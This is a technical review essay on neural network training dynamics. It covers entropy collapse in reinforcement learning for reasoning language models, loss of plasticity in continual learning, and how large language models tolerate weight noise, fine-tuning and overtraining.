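*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) derives the general rule that, to a first approximation, entropy falls when the tokens with positive advantages are mostly ones to which the model already assigns high probability, and rises when they are mostly unlikely ones. The loop therefore depends on the problems as well as the algorithm, and entropy can rise on problems where the model's most likely answers are wrong.

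Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured the effect in 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained on mathematics and programming. Without measures to protect entropy, it dropped steeply at first and then continued towards zero. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 steps accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the improvement in test scores. The relation between the score R and the entropy H fitted a simple curve:

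R = −a·e^H + b

The coefficients a and b depend on the model and the data. At zero entropy the formula gives R = b − a, which Cui and colleagues interpret as a ceiling on reward. On this view, the model gains reward by losing entropy and stops improving when its entropy reaches zero.

The curve alone cannot establish a causal link between entropy and scores. Both changed quickly at first and slowly later, so a smooth curve would probably fit them whether or not one caused the other. In the three-answer example, the score also rises as entropy falls, but it is limited by how few wrong answers remain to be removed. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points to conflicting findings about how entropy affects performance and asks whether there is a direct causal relationship.

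The interventions are better evidence. Cui and colleagues restricted updates on the tokens that contribute most to the fall in entropy. Their KL-Cov method penalises changes to the model's probabilities at these tokens, while Clip-Cov blocks the updates for some of them. In a later re-implementation, *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) applies the KL-Cov penalty to just 0.02% of tokens. verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation that accompanies the code, gives these test scores for two sizes of Qwen2.5 model:

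| Method | Average, 7 billion parameters | Average, 32 billion | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, the standard method | 38.6 | 45.8 | 21.8 |
| Clip-Higher | 38.8 | 47.2 | 35.6 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 32.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 36.8 |

When entropy under GRPO had levelled off, entropy under KL-Cov was still more than ten times higher, and KL-Cov also scored better. The tradeoff between entropy and reward is therefore not fixed. KL-Cov preserved variety by applying a penalty at a few tokens to interrupt the feedback loop. However, the variety may not have caused the higher scores, because the penalty also made the updates more conservative.

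Rewarding the model for high entropy, a more obvious remedy, has worked less well. Cui and colleagues found simple versions ineffective, and *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) proposes limiting and adjusting this reward during training.

Clip-Higher changes another part of the algorithm. Most of these methods reuse each set of answers for several updates, and they stop pushing a token once its probability has moved too far, typically by 20%. A token at 1% can therefore rise only to 1.2%, whereas one at 90% can rise to 100%, so the upper limit mainly holds back rare tokens. Clip-Higher raises this limit, for example to 28%. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses how the upper and lower limits push entropy in opposite directions.

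Rounding errors cause some of the entropy collapse. Petrenko and colleagues show that rounding in a common 16-bit number format makes probability ratios look too large on average. Rare tokens then reach the upper limit too early, and the probabilities of unsuccessful tokens can fall further than intended. Both effects reduce entropy. Anyone who measures the feedback loop without correcting this error will overestimate it.

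*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that the clipping limits, the reuse of old answers and the diversity of the training data all affect entropy. It also finds that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of entropy collapse.

Researchers also disagree about which measure of entropy matters. Cui and colleagues found that lower entropy went with higher scores within a run. Petrenko and colleagues compared different runs and found that those with more entropy over all of training did better. Runs that differed in entropy only during the last steps had similar scores, so the current entropy alone does not determine the score.

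*Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) reports that Clip-Higher prevents entropy collapse, but that performance still stalls later. It also describes the opposite failure, entropy explosion, in which the model's choices become so random that noise obscures the training signal.

A fully collapsed model is close to an invariant set. If it always writes the same answer to a problem, every answer gets the same score, all advantages are zero and the scores no longer change the weights. A model that has not fully collapsed still gets a training signal, but rarely. If alternatives to the most likely answer have a combined probability of 1%, a set of eight answers contains at least one alternative only about 8% of the time. The model can then stay almost unchanged for a long time even if a better answer exists.

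### Preventing a pattern and reversing it

The four cases support different parts of the claim that a pattern reinforces itself:

| Pattern | Does it grow from a small start? | Did interrupting the loop prevent it? | Does it persist once the cause is gone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal use of experts | Yes, from nearly equal loads | Yes | Not tested |
| Attention sinks | Yes in a small transformer, but ever more slowly in the theory | Yes, though the change also made sinks unnecessary | Not tested |
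| Gradient starvation | The weaker feature falls behind, but the ratio need not grow | Largely, on coloured digits | Not tested; not in the two-feature example |
| Loss of variety | Common answers gain on rare ones, though entropy falls fastest early on | Yes, for entropy; the effect on scores is less certain | Not tested directly |

The last column is nearly empty because the researchers made their changes at the start of training. These experiments show how to prevent a pattern, but even an easily prevented pattern can be hard to undo once it has formed. The timing of a change can matter a great deal, as it did when researchers suppressed grammatical attention in BERT and lifted the suppression at different points in training.

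The same design would work here. Experimenters could save checkpoints as the imbalance or collapse develops and apply the remedy at each one. If the network recovered equally well from every checkpoint, the pattern would depend on a continuing cause. If recovery from later checkpoints was slower or failed, the earlier training would have left problems that the remedy doesn't address, such as experts that never learned anything or answers that the model no longer samples.

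## Training on one task after another: lost plasticity and reduced capacity

Most of the experiments in the previous section prevented a pattern from forming. To test whether a state that has already formed hampers later learning, researchers train a network on one task, switch it to another, and compare it with a freshly initialised network of the same design trained only on the second task. If the first network does worse on the second task after the same amount of training on it, it has lost plasticity. This is different from forgetting, in which a network does badly on the old task.

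Some researchers measure lost plasticity by how well the network fits its new training data, and others by its accuracy on examples it has not seen. A network can lose one of these abilities without losing the other.

### Starting from a trained network

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, tested a case in which the task does not change at all. They trained a network on a random half of an image collection until it converged, then continued on the whole collection. A second network trained on the whole collection from random weights. The table shows accuracy on held-out images:

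| Network and optimiser | Data | Fresh start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, SGD | CIFAR-10 | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| ResNet-18, Adam | CIFAR-10 | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| ResNet-18, Adam | CIFAR-100 | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| ResNet-18, Adam | SVHN (house numbers) | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| Three-layer tanh network, Adam | CIFAR-10 | 39.4% | 36.1% |
| Logistic regression, SGD | CIFAR-10 | 40.5% | 39.6% |

The warm-started networks were less accurate on new images than the fresh ones, but they fitted their training data equally well, so they had not lost the ability to learn. Warm-starting reduced the accuracy of logistic regression only slightly. Its loss is convex and has no separate minima, so the starting point should hardly matter. For a ResNet, a few epochs of training on the first half of the data were enough to reduce accuracy on new images.

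Ash and Adams then tried about 144 combinations of learning rate and batch size across the two phases. Some warm-started ResNets did catch up with freshly initialized ones, but they took about as long to train, and their final weights had little correlation with their starting weights. Training can therefore leave the warm-started state if the settings are right.

Their remedy, called shrink and perturb, multiplies every weight by a number between 0 and 1 and adds a little random noise before training continues. It may help partly because new images produce much larger gradients than old ones in a warm-started network, and shrinking the weights evens this out. For example, halving every weight in a ReLU network with three layers of weights and no biases divides the output by eight. An old example with m = 4 then has m = 0.5, and its cross-entropy factor from the previous section, 1/(1 + e^m),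 rises from 0.018 to 0.38.

### Thousands of tasks

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on much longer sequences. Each task in their main test was to distinguish two randomly chosen kinds of ImageNet picture, such as cats and houses, after 250 passes through 1,200 training images. Later tasks were no harder on average than earlier ones, so falling accuracy meant the network was learning less well. Networks reached up to 88% accuracy on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, at every step size shown, they were either only slightly better than a linear network or worse. Dohare and colleagues reset the output layer before each task, so the damage must have been in the earlier layers.

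In a second test, an 18-layer residual network started with five classes from CIFAR-100 and received five more at a time, while still training on all the old ones. This is close to repeating Ash and Adams's warm start 19 times, but with weight decay, altered images and a learning rate that returned to a high value at each stage. Because more classes make the task harder, Dohare and colleagues compared the network at each stage with one trained from scratch on the same classes. Earlier training improved accuracy up to about 40 classes, then reduced it by a growing amount. With all 100 classes, the network's accuracy was 5% below that of the network trained from scratch.

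Reinforcement learning can cause the same problem without any change of task, because the data change as the agent's behaviour changes. Dohare and colleagues used PPO, a standard algorithm, to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk. Its performance improved for about 3 million training steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. Most of the network's neurons had become dormant by the end.

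Two later groups also observed a decline. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, reproduced it in much smaller networks on two of Dohare and colleagues' other test problems. The networks' ability to learn new tasks rose quickly at first, then gradually fell. Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, found that training accuracy fell over a sequence of 40 tasks made from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

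### Resetting little-used neurons

Dohare and colleagues propose a remedy called continual backpropagation, which resets a few neurons during training. It scores each neuron by the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights, averaged over recent steps. It periodically gives the lowest-scoring neuron new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. In the CIFAR-100 test, it reset a neuron about once every 200 updates in a layer of 512.

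A new neuron does not affect the network's output at first, because its outgoing weights are zero. If its incoming weights were zero too, training would never move it out of the invariant set of vanished neurons. Its random incoming weights give it a nonzero activation, so its outgoing weights receive a gradient. The algorithm also protects new neurons from another reset until they have had time to become useful.

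Continual backpropagation eliminated the loss of plasticity in the CIFAR-100 test and did best on the ImageNet pairs. Dohare and colleagues conclude that sustained learning requires a random component that gradient descent does not supply, but their own results are mixed. On the ImageNet pairs, a network with an ordinary penalty on large weights, which adds no randomness, kept improving for at least 5,000 tasks. The penalty was not enough on Permuted MNIST, where each task rearranges the pixels of the handwritten digits differently.

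Resets replace inactive neurons, but they also keep some weights small and make the neurons' outputs more varied, so their success does not establish the cause of the problem either.

### Measuring variety among neurons

Researchers often describe a network that has lost plasticity as having a low effective rank. Take the outputs of one layer on many inputs and let M be the matrix of correlations between its neurons. Joudaki and colleagues define a smooth version of rank as

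(tr M)²/‖M‖²

where tr M is the sum of the eigenvalues of M and ‖M‖² is the sum of their squares. With four equal eigenvalues the result is 4. If the eigenvalues have shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, it is 1.06.

The number depends heavily on the definition, so the same layer could seem to have lost nearly all of its variety or none. Most of the experiments in this section instead use the exponential of the entropy of the singular values of the layer's outputs. If these shares are proportional to the squares of the singular values, that formula gives about 2.2. Dohare and colleagues also count how many singular values make up 99% of their total, which gives 4.

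When effective rank is low, the weaker directions can still be present, but gradient descent may learn along them very slowly. For example, suppose a linear output layer learns from features with the uneven shares above, using a step size of 1/0.97. Gradient descent removes the error along the strongest direction in one step, but needs about 445 steps to remove 99% of the error along each of the others. If the four shares were equal, one step of a suitable size would remove the error along all four directions. With the uneven shares, a much larger step would make training unstable along the strongest direction.

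*Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) makes the same argument about whole networks using the tangent kernel, which Fort and colleagues tracked in their branched runs. If the next task is unknown, the network is best prepared when the kernel's eigenvalues are equal. Scaling up the whole kernel does not help, because the step size then has to shrink in proportion.

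### Why exact copies stay together

Joudaki and colleagues try to explain why training does not repair the damage. They describe lost plasticity as confinement to an invariant set, and they study sets with cloned units and sets with frozen units.

The result for identical neurons generalises to cloned neurons, which compute the same output and receive the same error signal even if their weights differ. Suppose two cloned neurons, each with output h, feed two neurons in the next layer. The first applies weights 3 and 1 to them, and the second applies 1 and 3, so both receive 4h. If both also get the same error signal δ, the gradient is hδ for each of the four weights. A step that changes one weight by −0.1 changes them all by −0.1, so the two next-layer neurons still receive equal input. This holds for every batch, and for momentum and Adam if their stored averages start equal.

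Joudaki and colleagues list weight decay as a possible exception, but ordinary weight decay multiplies all weights by the same factor, so equal sums stay equal. Weight decay would break the symmetry only if it acted differently on different weights.

They tested the theory by training a network on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs, doubling its width with exact copies of its neurons, and training the wider network for another 500 epochs. To see whether the copies stayed together, they measured the share of variation in individual neurons' outputs that the average of each group of copies explained. With SGD or Adam, the copies never separated, and the wider network remained limited to what the narrower one could compute.

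A neuron is frozen when its activation function is flat at every input it receives, because its incoming weights then get no gradient. For example, a ReLU neuron that computes σ(x − 2) outputs zero for every x between 0 and 1, so it learns nothing from data in that range.

### Whether these states are traps

Joudaki and colleagues call the invariant sets "traps". The term is accurate for exact copies as long as nothing treats the copies differently. But the experiment placed the network directly on the set, so it confirms that training stays there and doesn't test whether training approaches the set from nearby.

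Joudaki and colleagues conclude from tests with added noise that such sets are often unstable or shaped like saddles. In the fully connected networks, a single step with noise of about 1% of the gradient's size was enough for the copies to start separating. Vision transformers also left the set after a small disturbance, but they stayed close to it. The landscape there may be almost flat, so that escape takes much longer, or something may hold the network nearby. Tracking the network's distance from the set after disturbances of several sizes could distinguish these explanations, since an attracting set would pull the network back.

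Joudaki and colleagues' stability condition uses only the curvature of the loss in directions leading away from the set. Curvature alone does not determine stability under SGD, which can stay near such a set even where the loss curves downwards, as in stochastic collapse and the two-neuron model of Zhao and colleagues.

Joudaki and colleagues trained networks on 40 tasks in sequence, each with five new classes and lasting 500 steps. As training accuracy fell, the proportion of dead or duplicate neurons rose, to a degree that depended on the architecture. But the duplicates were far from exact copies, since two neurons counted as duplicates if the cosine similarity of their outputs was above 0.95. For two ReLU neurons in Zhao and colleagues' model, a similarity of 0.95 corresponds to weights about 19 degrees apart, and one input in ten activates only one of them. In that model, SGD easily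 separates such neurons when doing so reduces the loss. Joudaki and colleagues also counted a neuron as dead if it was silent on more than 95% of examples, so some "dead" neurons could still learn from the rest. The theorem about exact invariance does not apply to either group.

A truly frozen neuron can also recover if its inputs change. The neuron σ(x − 2) becomes active again when a new task includes values of x above 2. In deeper layers this can happen during a single task, because the layers below are still learning. Dohare and colleagues state that a dead neuron in the first layer stays dead forever on Permuted MNIST, where pixel values lie between 0 and 1. But this is guaranteed only if the neuron's bias and positive weights sum to zero or less. Otherwise, a new permutation could put bright pixels on the positive weights and revive it.

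Joudaki and colleagues also tried a remedy after the damage had occurred, a test missing for the other patterns discussed in the previous section. They trained a small network on a regression task in which some of the input bits flipped from time to time. During the first 2.5 million examples, they used ordinary SGD, and the effective rank fell while the error rose. They then switched to continual backpropagation for another 2.5 million examples, and the rank rose while the error fell. The damage was therefore not permanent, although ordinary training had not repaired it. It is still unknown whether a network that recovers in this way can learn as well as a fresh one.

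In the same task, wider networks developed more duplicate neurons and benefited more from the switch. But on Permuted MNIST, Dohare and colleagues found that the smallest networks lost the most plasticity. The two tasks differ in so many ways that it is hard to predict what would happen in much larger networks.

### Several separate causes

Networks can lose plasticity through mechanisms other than frozen and cloned units. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) looked for causes that can operate independently of one another.

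One cause is the size of the numbers a network has to predict. They trained networks on MNIST images with random target values, all raised by the same constant, and then gave them new random targets. The larger the constant, the worse the networks learned the second set, even though the first task stayed the same throughout training. Further analysis suggests that the networks stored the constant in a single direction of their features, which became much larger than the others. This is the uneven case from the rank example, and it can occur without dead neurons or copies.

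Sudden changes are another cause. Lyle and colleagues trained convolutional networks to memorise random labels for CIFAR-10 images and regularly replaced some of the labels. They adjusted the schedule so that each network received the same total number of new labels. Replacing 1% of the labels at a time did little harm, but replacing 10% at a time caused a much faster decline, and larger changes were worse still.

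They also followed a small network immediately after its labels changed. The number of dead neurons rose sharply during the first phase of learning the new labels, when the inputs to many neurons shifted at once. In convolutional networks, many neurons became linear at this stage. A ReLU neuron becomes linear when its input is always positive, because it then passes that input on unchanged. Gradients still flow through the neuron, so its weights can still change, but it adds no nonlinearity to the network.

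Weight growth also causes lost plasticity, since it can make the loss landscape sharper and the output more sensitive to each update. Lyle and colleagues found that no single remedy worked against every cause. Combining layer normalisation, which standardises the inputs to neurons, with weight decay was highly effective on their artificial tasks and also helped in reinforcement learning on Atari games.

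Separate causes may explain why the same remedy can help in one experiment and harm in another. Weight decay keeps weights from growing, but in Zhao and colleagues' model it also draws near-clones together. Zhao and colleagues suggest pulling weights towards their initial values instead, which would move the near-clones apart. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, separated the exact copies in Joudaki and colleagues' fully connected networks but increased the loss of plasticity on Permuted MNIST.

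Results on normalisation also differ. Joudaki and colleagues found that networks with batch or layer normalisation generally kept a higher effective rank and had fewer dead and duplicate neurons, although normalisation alone did not separate neurons that were exact copies of each other. Dohare and colleagues tested a variant suited to learning from one example at a time, and found that it helped at first but later made performance worse than with no normalisation.

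### How well rank predicts learning

Reports of falling rank go back several years. Joudaki and colleagues cite work by Kumar and colleagues from 2021 on deep reinforcement learning, and Dohare and colleagues found a marked fall in rank in their walking robot's network. These observations don't show that the lower rank caused the poor learning. On Permuted MNIST, the two often changed together but sometimes did not. The table compares several methods with plain SGD:

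| Method | Dead neurons | Effective rank | Loss of plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on large weights | kept increasing | lower | smaller |
| Shrink and perturb | fewer | lower | almost none |
| Dropout | similar | similar | greater |
| Online normalisation | fewer at first, more later | higher at first, lower later | performance better at first, worse later |
| Adam | about 60% | large early fall | severe |

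The results for Adam and normalisation fit the idea that low rank harms learning. Shrink and perturb is a counterexample, because the network kept nearly all its plasticity despite having a lower effective rank than it did with plain SGD. With dropout, plasticity fell further, although none of the measured quantities differed much.

High rank does not guarantee that a network can learn, either. Wang and colleagues prove this by constructing high-rank networks that cannot. A simple case of this kind has 100 possible inputs. The hidden neurons respond differently to each of the first 98 and not at all to the last two, so the effective rank is 98. All output weights are zero. The new task requires an output of 0 for the first 98 inputs, +1 for the 99th and −1 for the last. The output layer gets no gradient because the hidden neurons do not respond to the only two inputs with errors, and the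 hidden layer gets none because the output weights are zero. The network therefore never changes, whatever the step size. A sufficiently wide network with random hidden weights could remove most of the error in one step.

To see how often such measures fail in practice, Wang and colleagues saved checkpoints while networks trained on long sequences of tasks. They then trained each checkpoint on new tasks and recorded the percentage by which the loss fell. For every pair of checkpoints, they checked whether a measure correctly picked the one that would learn more. These are the results after 100 steps:

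| Measure | Slowly changing regression | Permuted MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Optimization readiness | 97.7% | 89.9% |
| Effective rank of the last hidden layer | 70.4% | 87.3% |
| Rank of the tangent kernel | 77.9% | not measured |
| Rank of the Hessian | 74.6% | 71.7% |
| Share of active neurons | 67.9% | 39.1% |

Guessing would be right about half the time, so effective rank was a fairly good predictor on Permuted MNIST and a weak one on the regression task. The share of active neurons did worse than guessing on Permuted MNIST. Ties counted as errors, which puts measures with few possible values at a disadvantage, and the regression network had only ten hidden neurons. Measuring activity can also miss the problem entirely. In Zhao and colleagues' model, each of the two near-clones is active on half of all inputs, however similar they become.

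Optimization readiness is Wang and colleagues' own measure:

(‖g‖²/L) × (‖g‖²/E‖ĝ‖²)

Here L is the loss on the new task, g is its full gradient, ĝ is the gradient from one batch, and E is the average over batches. The first factor is large if the gradient is large relative to the remaining loss, and the second is close to 1 if different batches give similar gradients. Unlike rank, the measure uses the correct answers for the new task, so its success at predicting the first steps is unsurprising. It can show that a network is about to learn badly, but not why.

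### Whether compression is to blame

Joudaki and colleagues argue that the compression that helps a network generalise on one task leaves it unable to learn later ones. Dohare and colleagues propose a similar explanation for their results, in which training finds a low-rank solution to each task, the next task starts from that solution, and the rank falls a little further each time.

The argument relies partly on neural collapse, a pattern seen late in the training of classifiers. A layer's outputs for all the images in one class become nearly identical, and the class averages spread out evenly. With five classes, the layer then uses only four directions around the overall average, even if it has hundreds of neurons. This could plausibly slow learning if the next task depends on differences that the layer no longer represents.

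However, Joudaki and colleagues link only cloned units to compression. They attribute frozen units partly to the opposite pressure, for more varied features, which pushes neurons towards the flat parts of their activation functions. Their theorem on how a nonlinear layer changes the correlations between normally distributed inputs shows that the layer stops increasing the rank when every pair of neurons is either uncorrelated or perfectly correlated. Cloned units meet this condition, but so does a layer whose neurons are all uncorrelated, which has the highest possible rank. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that training leads to clones.

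The timing also fits poorly with compression as a general explanation. Ash and Adams found damage after a few epochs, whereas neural collapse occurs in the final phase of training. Lyle and colleagues saw neurons die just after a change of task, not during the late refinement of the old one. In the CIFAR-100 test, training on earlier classes helped until there were about 40 of them. Compression could still contribute in long sequences of tasks, but these results make it unlikely to be the only cause.

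Some specialisation is also unavoidable. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* points out that learning features means making the network more responsive in the directions the current task needs. The paper therefore aims to keep the tangent kernel reasonably even without forcing it to stay uniform.

A direct test would train two groups of networks to the same accuracy on a first task, using a penalty in one group to keep its features varied. The groups would also need to match in weight size and number of dead neurons before training on a second task. If the group with more varied features learned the second task better, compression would be the likely reason the other group learned worse. Shrink and perturb doesn't provide this test because it changes rank, weight size and dead neurons together.

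Low rank is also weak evidence that a network has lost capacity, the range of functions it could still learn. If 512 neurons form 256 pairs of exact clones, the layer can compute only what 256 neurons could, and ordinary training cannot change that. But 512 different neurons can also produce outputs of rank 4 on a five-class task after neural collapse. Their weights still differ, so their outputs may differ on new images in ways they did not on the old ones. Measuring rank on inputs from the next task, as Dohare and colleagues did on Permuted MNIST, gives a better idea of the features available when that task begins, though training on the task may be able to change them.

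## Perturbing and fine-tuning large language models

Developers usually train a large language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection. Fine-tuning continues training on far fewer examples, for instance to make the model follow instructions. Several groups have argued that pre-training leaves a model in a "basin" that shapes everything afterward. Some of their experiments measure how much disturbance a model tolerates, and others measure where further training takes it.

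### Copies that stay connected

The idea comes from image classifiers. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned separate copies of a network pre-trained on ImageNet on other kinds of image. They found no barrier on the straight line between the weights of two fine-tuned copies. Networks trained on the same images from random weights had clear barriers between them, even when they started from the same random weights.

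One possible reason is that fine-tuning hardly moves the copies. The table shows how far apart pairs of networks ended up in parameter space:

| Images | Two fine-tuned copies | Two networks trained from random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 193 | 815 |
| Clip art | 178 | 822 |
| Quick drawings | 219 | 777 |
| Chest X-rays | 200 | 255 |

Distance can't fully explain the barrier between the other pair, because on the X-rays the fine-tuned copies were almost as far apart and had no barrier.

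Neyshabur and colleagues say that the copies stay in the same basin. They define a basin as a convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points) with nearly constant loss inside and higher loss outside. This is a strict definition of a low-loss region, and it doesn't depend on where training goes.

They also fine-tuned from earlier pre-training checkpoints. For quick drawings, using checkpoints from after epoch 10 barely improved final accuracy, while for photographs and clip art, accuracy kept improving until about epoch 60. They suggest that pre-training enters its final region partway through, and that fine-tuning can start from any checkpoint after that without losing accuracy.

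Juneja and colleagues found that fine-tuned language classifiers fell into clusters with loss barriers between them, so a pre-trained model may favour a small set of regions instead of a single one. They also looked for a neuron order within each attention head that would match the models better, but the existing order was already the best match.

Pre-training therefore limits which regions fine-tuning reaches. But the copies may stay in a region only because they start there and nothing in the new data pushes them out.

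### Adding noise to the weights

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, measured how much a language model's weights can change before it stops working. (This group is separate from those that studied stochastic collapse and BERT.) They added Gaussian noise to every weight of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, and tested them on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety.

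Scores held steady up to a certain amount of noise and then collapsed. For Qwen2.5-7B, the mathematics score stayed at 0.84 and the general knowledge score at 0.76 until the noise had a standard deviation of 0.0015. The coding scores were:

| Noise per weight | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding score | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0 |

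The edge is steep but not perfectly sharp. The model loses 14 points over the first 0.004 of noise, then the remaining 74 over the next 0.002.

The flat region grew with model size across six Qwen2.5 models. The smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, had no clear flat region, while the largest, with 32 billion, had one nearly twice as wide as that of the 7-billion-parameter model. Widths are hard to compare exactly because they depend on the scale of the weights as well as on what the model computes. For example, halving an attention head's key weights and doubling its query weights leaves its output unchanged, but the key weights then tolerate only half as much noise.

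Chen and colleagues also claim that pre-training creates a broad region for basic abilities and that later training creates narrower regions near it for skills such as coding. The experiments don't separate the two stages, since all the language models in these comparisons had already been trained to follow instructions or chat.

### What the statistical test covers

Each of these curves follows one random direction, so Chen and colleagues tested statistically whether other directions are similar. They sampled random directions for Qwen2.5-7B and counted how many left its score unchanged on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse. They then calculated a Clopper–Pearson bound, the lowest true share of such directions that is still reasonably compatible with the count. If 90.3% of 100,000 sampled directions leave the score unchanged, the bound is just above 90%.

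They concluded with 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions preserve the score at a noise level of 0.01. At 0.02, the figure was 65%. The confidence level accounts only for sampling error, for one model on one benchmark.

The noise levels are also inconsistent. In the raw scores for the same model, the safety score was perfect only up to 0.001, and the coding score was zero by 0.006. The description of the test gives a range that ends at 0.003, well below 0.01. The test is therefore better evidence that most random directions look alike than of how wide the region is.

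Random directions are also very different from the ones that training follows. In 7 billion dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any particular direction, with a typical cosine of about 0.00001. A harmful direction could exist even if all 100,000 samples were harmless.

### Smooth changes behind a sharp edge

The main caveat is that the edge appears when answers are scored as right or wrong. When Chen and colleagues measured likelihood, the probability the model gives the correct text, it changed smoothly with the noise. They note that Peng and colleagues, who also used likelihood, had earlier found a gradual decline.

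A model's score can change suddenly even when its probabilities change gradually. Suppose a model always outputs its most likely token, and it gives the correct token a probability of 60% and a wrong one 30%. If noise changes these to 50% and 40%, the answer is still correct, although the loss on that token has risen from 0.51 to 0.69. If they reach 44% and 46%, the model outputs the wrong token.

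Chen and colleagues argue that this threshold doesn't fully explain the region, because perturbed models often worded their answers differently and still got them right. This shows that scores can hold steady when the output changes, but not that the underlying loss is flat.

Scores can also vary within the region. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) applied 1,000 random perturbations to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Many of the perturbed models did better on a particular task and worse on others. These improvements were more common in larger models, and common enough that trying random perturbations and keeping the best could improve a model.

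*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search with 300 perturbations at several noise levels, then retested the 20 best on new examples to exclude lucky scores. Behaviours with wider regions of weights that improved them were more likely to have at least one perturbation that still worked on the new examples. The share with such a perturbation was 17% in the widest quarter and zero in the narrowest. Width correlated moderately with the density of improvements (0.43 across 72 combinations of model and behaviour).

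All of these noise experiments show only that the models tolerate noise, because the researchers did not train the perturbed models further. To test for a pull back toward the original weights, one would resume pre-training from the perturbed weights and compare the run with an unperturbed copy trained on the same batches. If the perturbed model recovered its old abilities, one would then need to check whether its weights had returned or had reached another setting that works equally well.

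### Fine-tuning does more damage than noise

Chen and colleagues propose that random noise sets an upper limit on how much harm ordinary fine-tuning does, since fine-tuning is meant to improve a model. Their own measurements contradict this if one compares equal distances. They pre-trained a GPT-2 model with 127 million parameters, then measured its loss on the original kind of text after moving the weights in different ways:

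| Change to the weights | Average distance per weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.05 |
| Random noise | 0.005 | 3.07 |
| Random noise | 0.020 | 3.68 |
| Random noise | 0.035 | 7.41 |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics text | 0.0001 | 4.27 |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics text | 0.00035 | 7.64 |

Fine-tuning moved this model only a hundredth as far as the strongest noise did, but caused slightly more damage. Some fine-tuning directions therefore lead out of the region within a short distance. In some of these directions, safety scores fall well before other scores.

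A theorem in the paper limits how much a score can fall in any direction, but it applies only to a version of the model that averages over random noise. The guarantee is also very weak. For Qwen2.5-7B, it covers a total distance of about 0.01, whereas one of the group's ordinary fine-tuning runs, on the Alpaca instruction dataset, moved the model by 3.14.

Tolerance to noise still seems useful. Chen and colleagues trained another copy of the small GPT-2 model, adding fresh noise to its weights at every step. After 300,000 steps, its loss was slightly higher than an ordinary model's (2.97 compared with 2.94). After fine-tuning on Alpaca, its loss was lower (3.37 compared with 3.49). Training a model to tolerate noise can thus reduce forgetting, even though the distance a model tolerates under noise doesn't predict the distance it tolerates under fine-tuning.

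### When more pre-training makes a model fragile

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that longer pre-training made OLMo-1B, a model with a billion parameters, easier to disturb. They fine-tuned public checkpoints on instructions, choosing the best learning rate for each. The checkpoint pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one at 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning, but afterwards it scored up to 3% lower on following instructions and about 2% lower on a question-answering test. This put it level with a checkpoint that had half as much pre-training. If pre-training steadily drew a model deeper into a stable region, longer pre-training should have made the model harder to disturb.

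They call this catastrophic overtraining. It did not occur in OLMo models with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but those models had far fewer training tokens per parameter. In OLMo-1B, the decline began at about 2.5 trillion tokens, and a model seven times larger would need 17.5 trillion to reach the same ratio.

The public checkpoints came from a single run whose learning rate was falling, so later checkpoints differed in more than the amount of data. Springer and colleagues therefore pre-trained small models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens each, lowering the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. They then added noise of a fixed size, which harmed models more the longer they had trained. With more pre-training, the noised models' predictions first improved and then got worse. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar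 effect, and on some tasks longer pre-training also made the models worse at the new task.

The linear network of Saxe and colleagues shows how this can happen. Each pattern that the network learns removes an error but adds weights that noise can disturb. In a network with layers of width d and noise of variance γ² in every weight, learning a pattern of strength a changes the expected squared error by

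2dγ²a − a²

With 2dγ² = 0.4, learning a pattern of strength 1 lowers the noisy network's error by 0.6, while learning one of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.04. Since the network learns strong patterns first, training eventually reaches patterns so weak that learning them adds more error through increased sensitivity to noise than it removes.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute the fragility to the learning rate. In the full-batch experiments of Cohen and colleagues, sharpness began to rise as soon as the step size was lowered. Rofin and colleagues propose that the falling learning rate late in pre-training likewise makes a language model sharper, and that a sharper model forgets more when fine-tuned. They note that nobody has definitively proved that language models follow the same dynamics, though several other groups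 have found higher sharpness after the learning rate falls.

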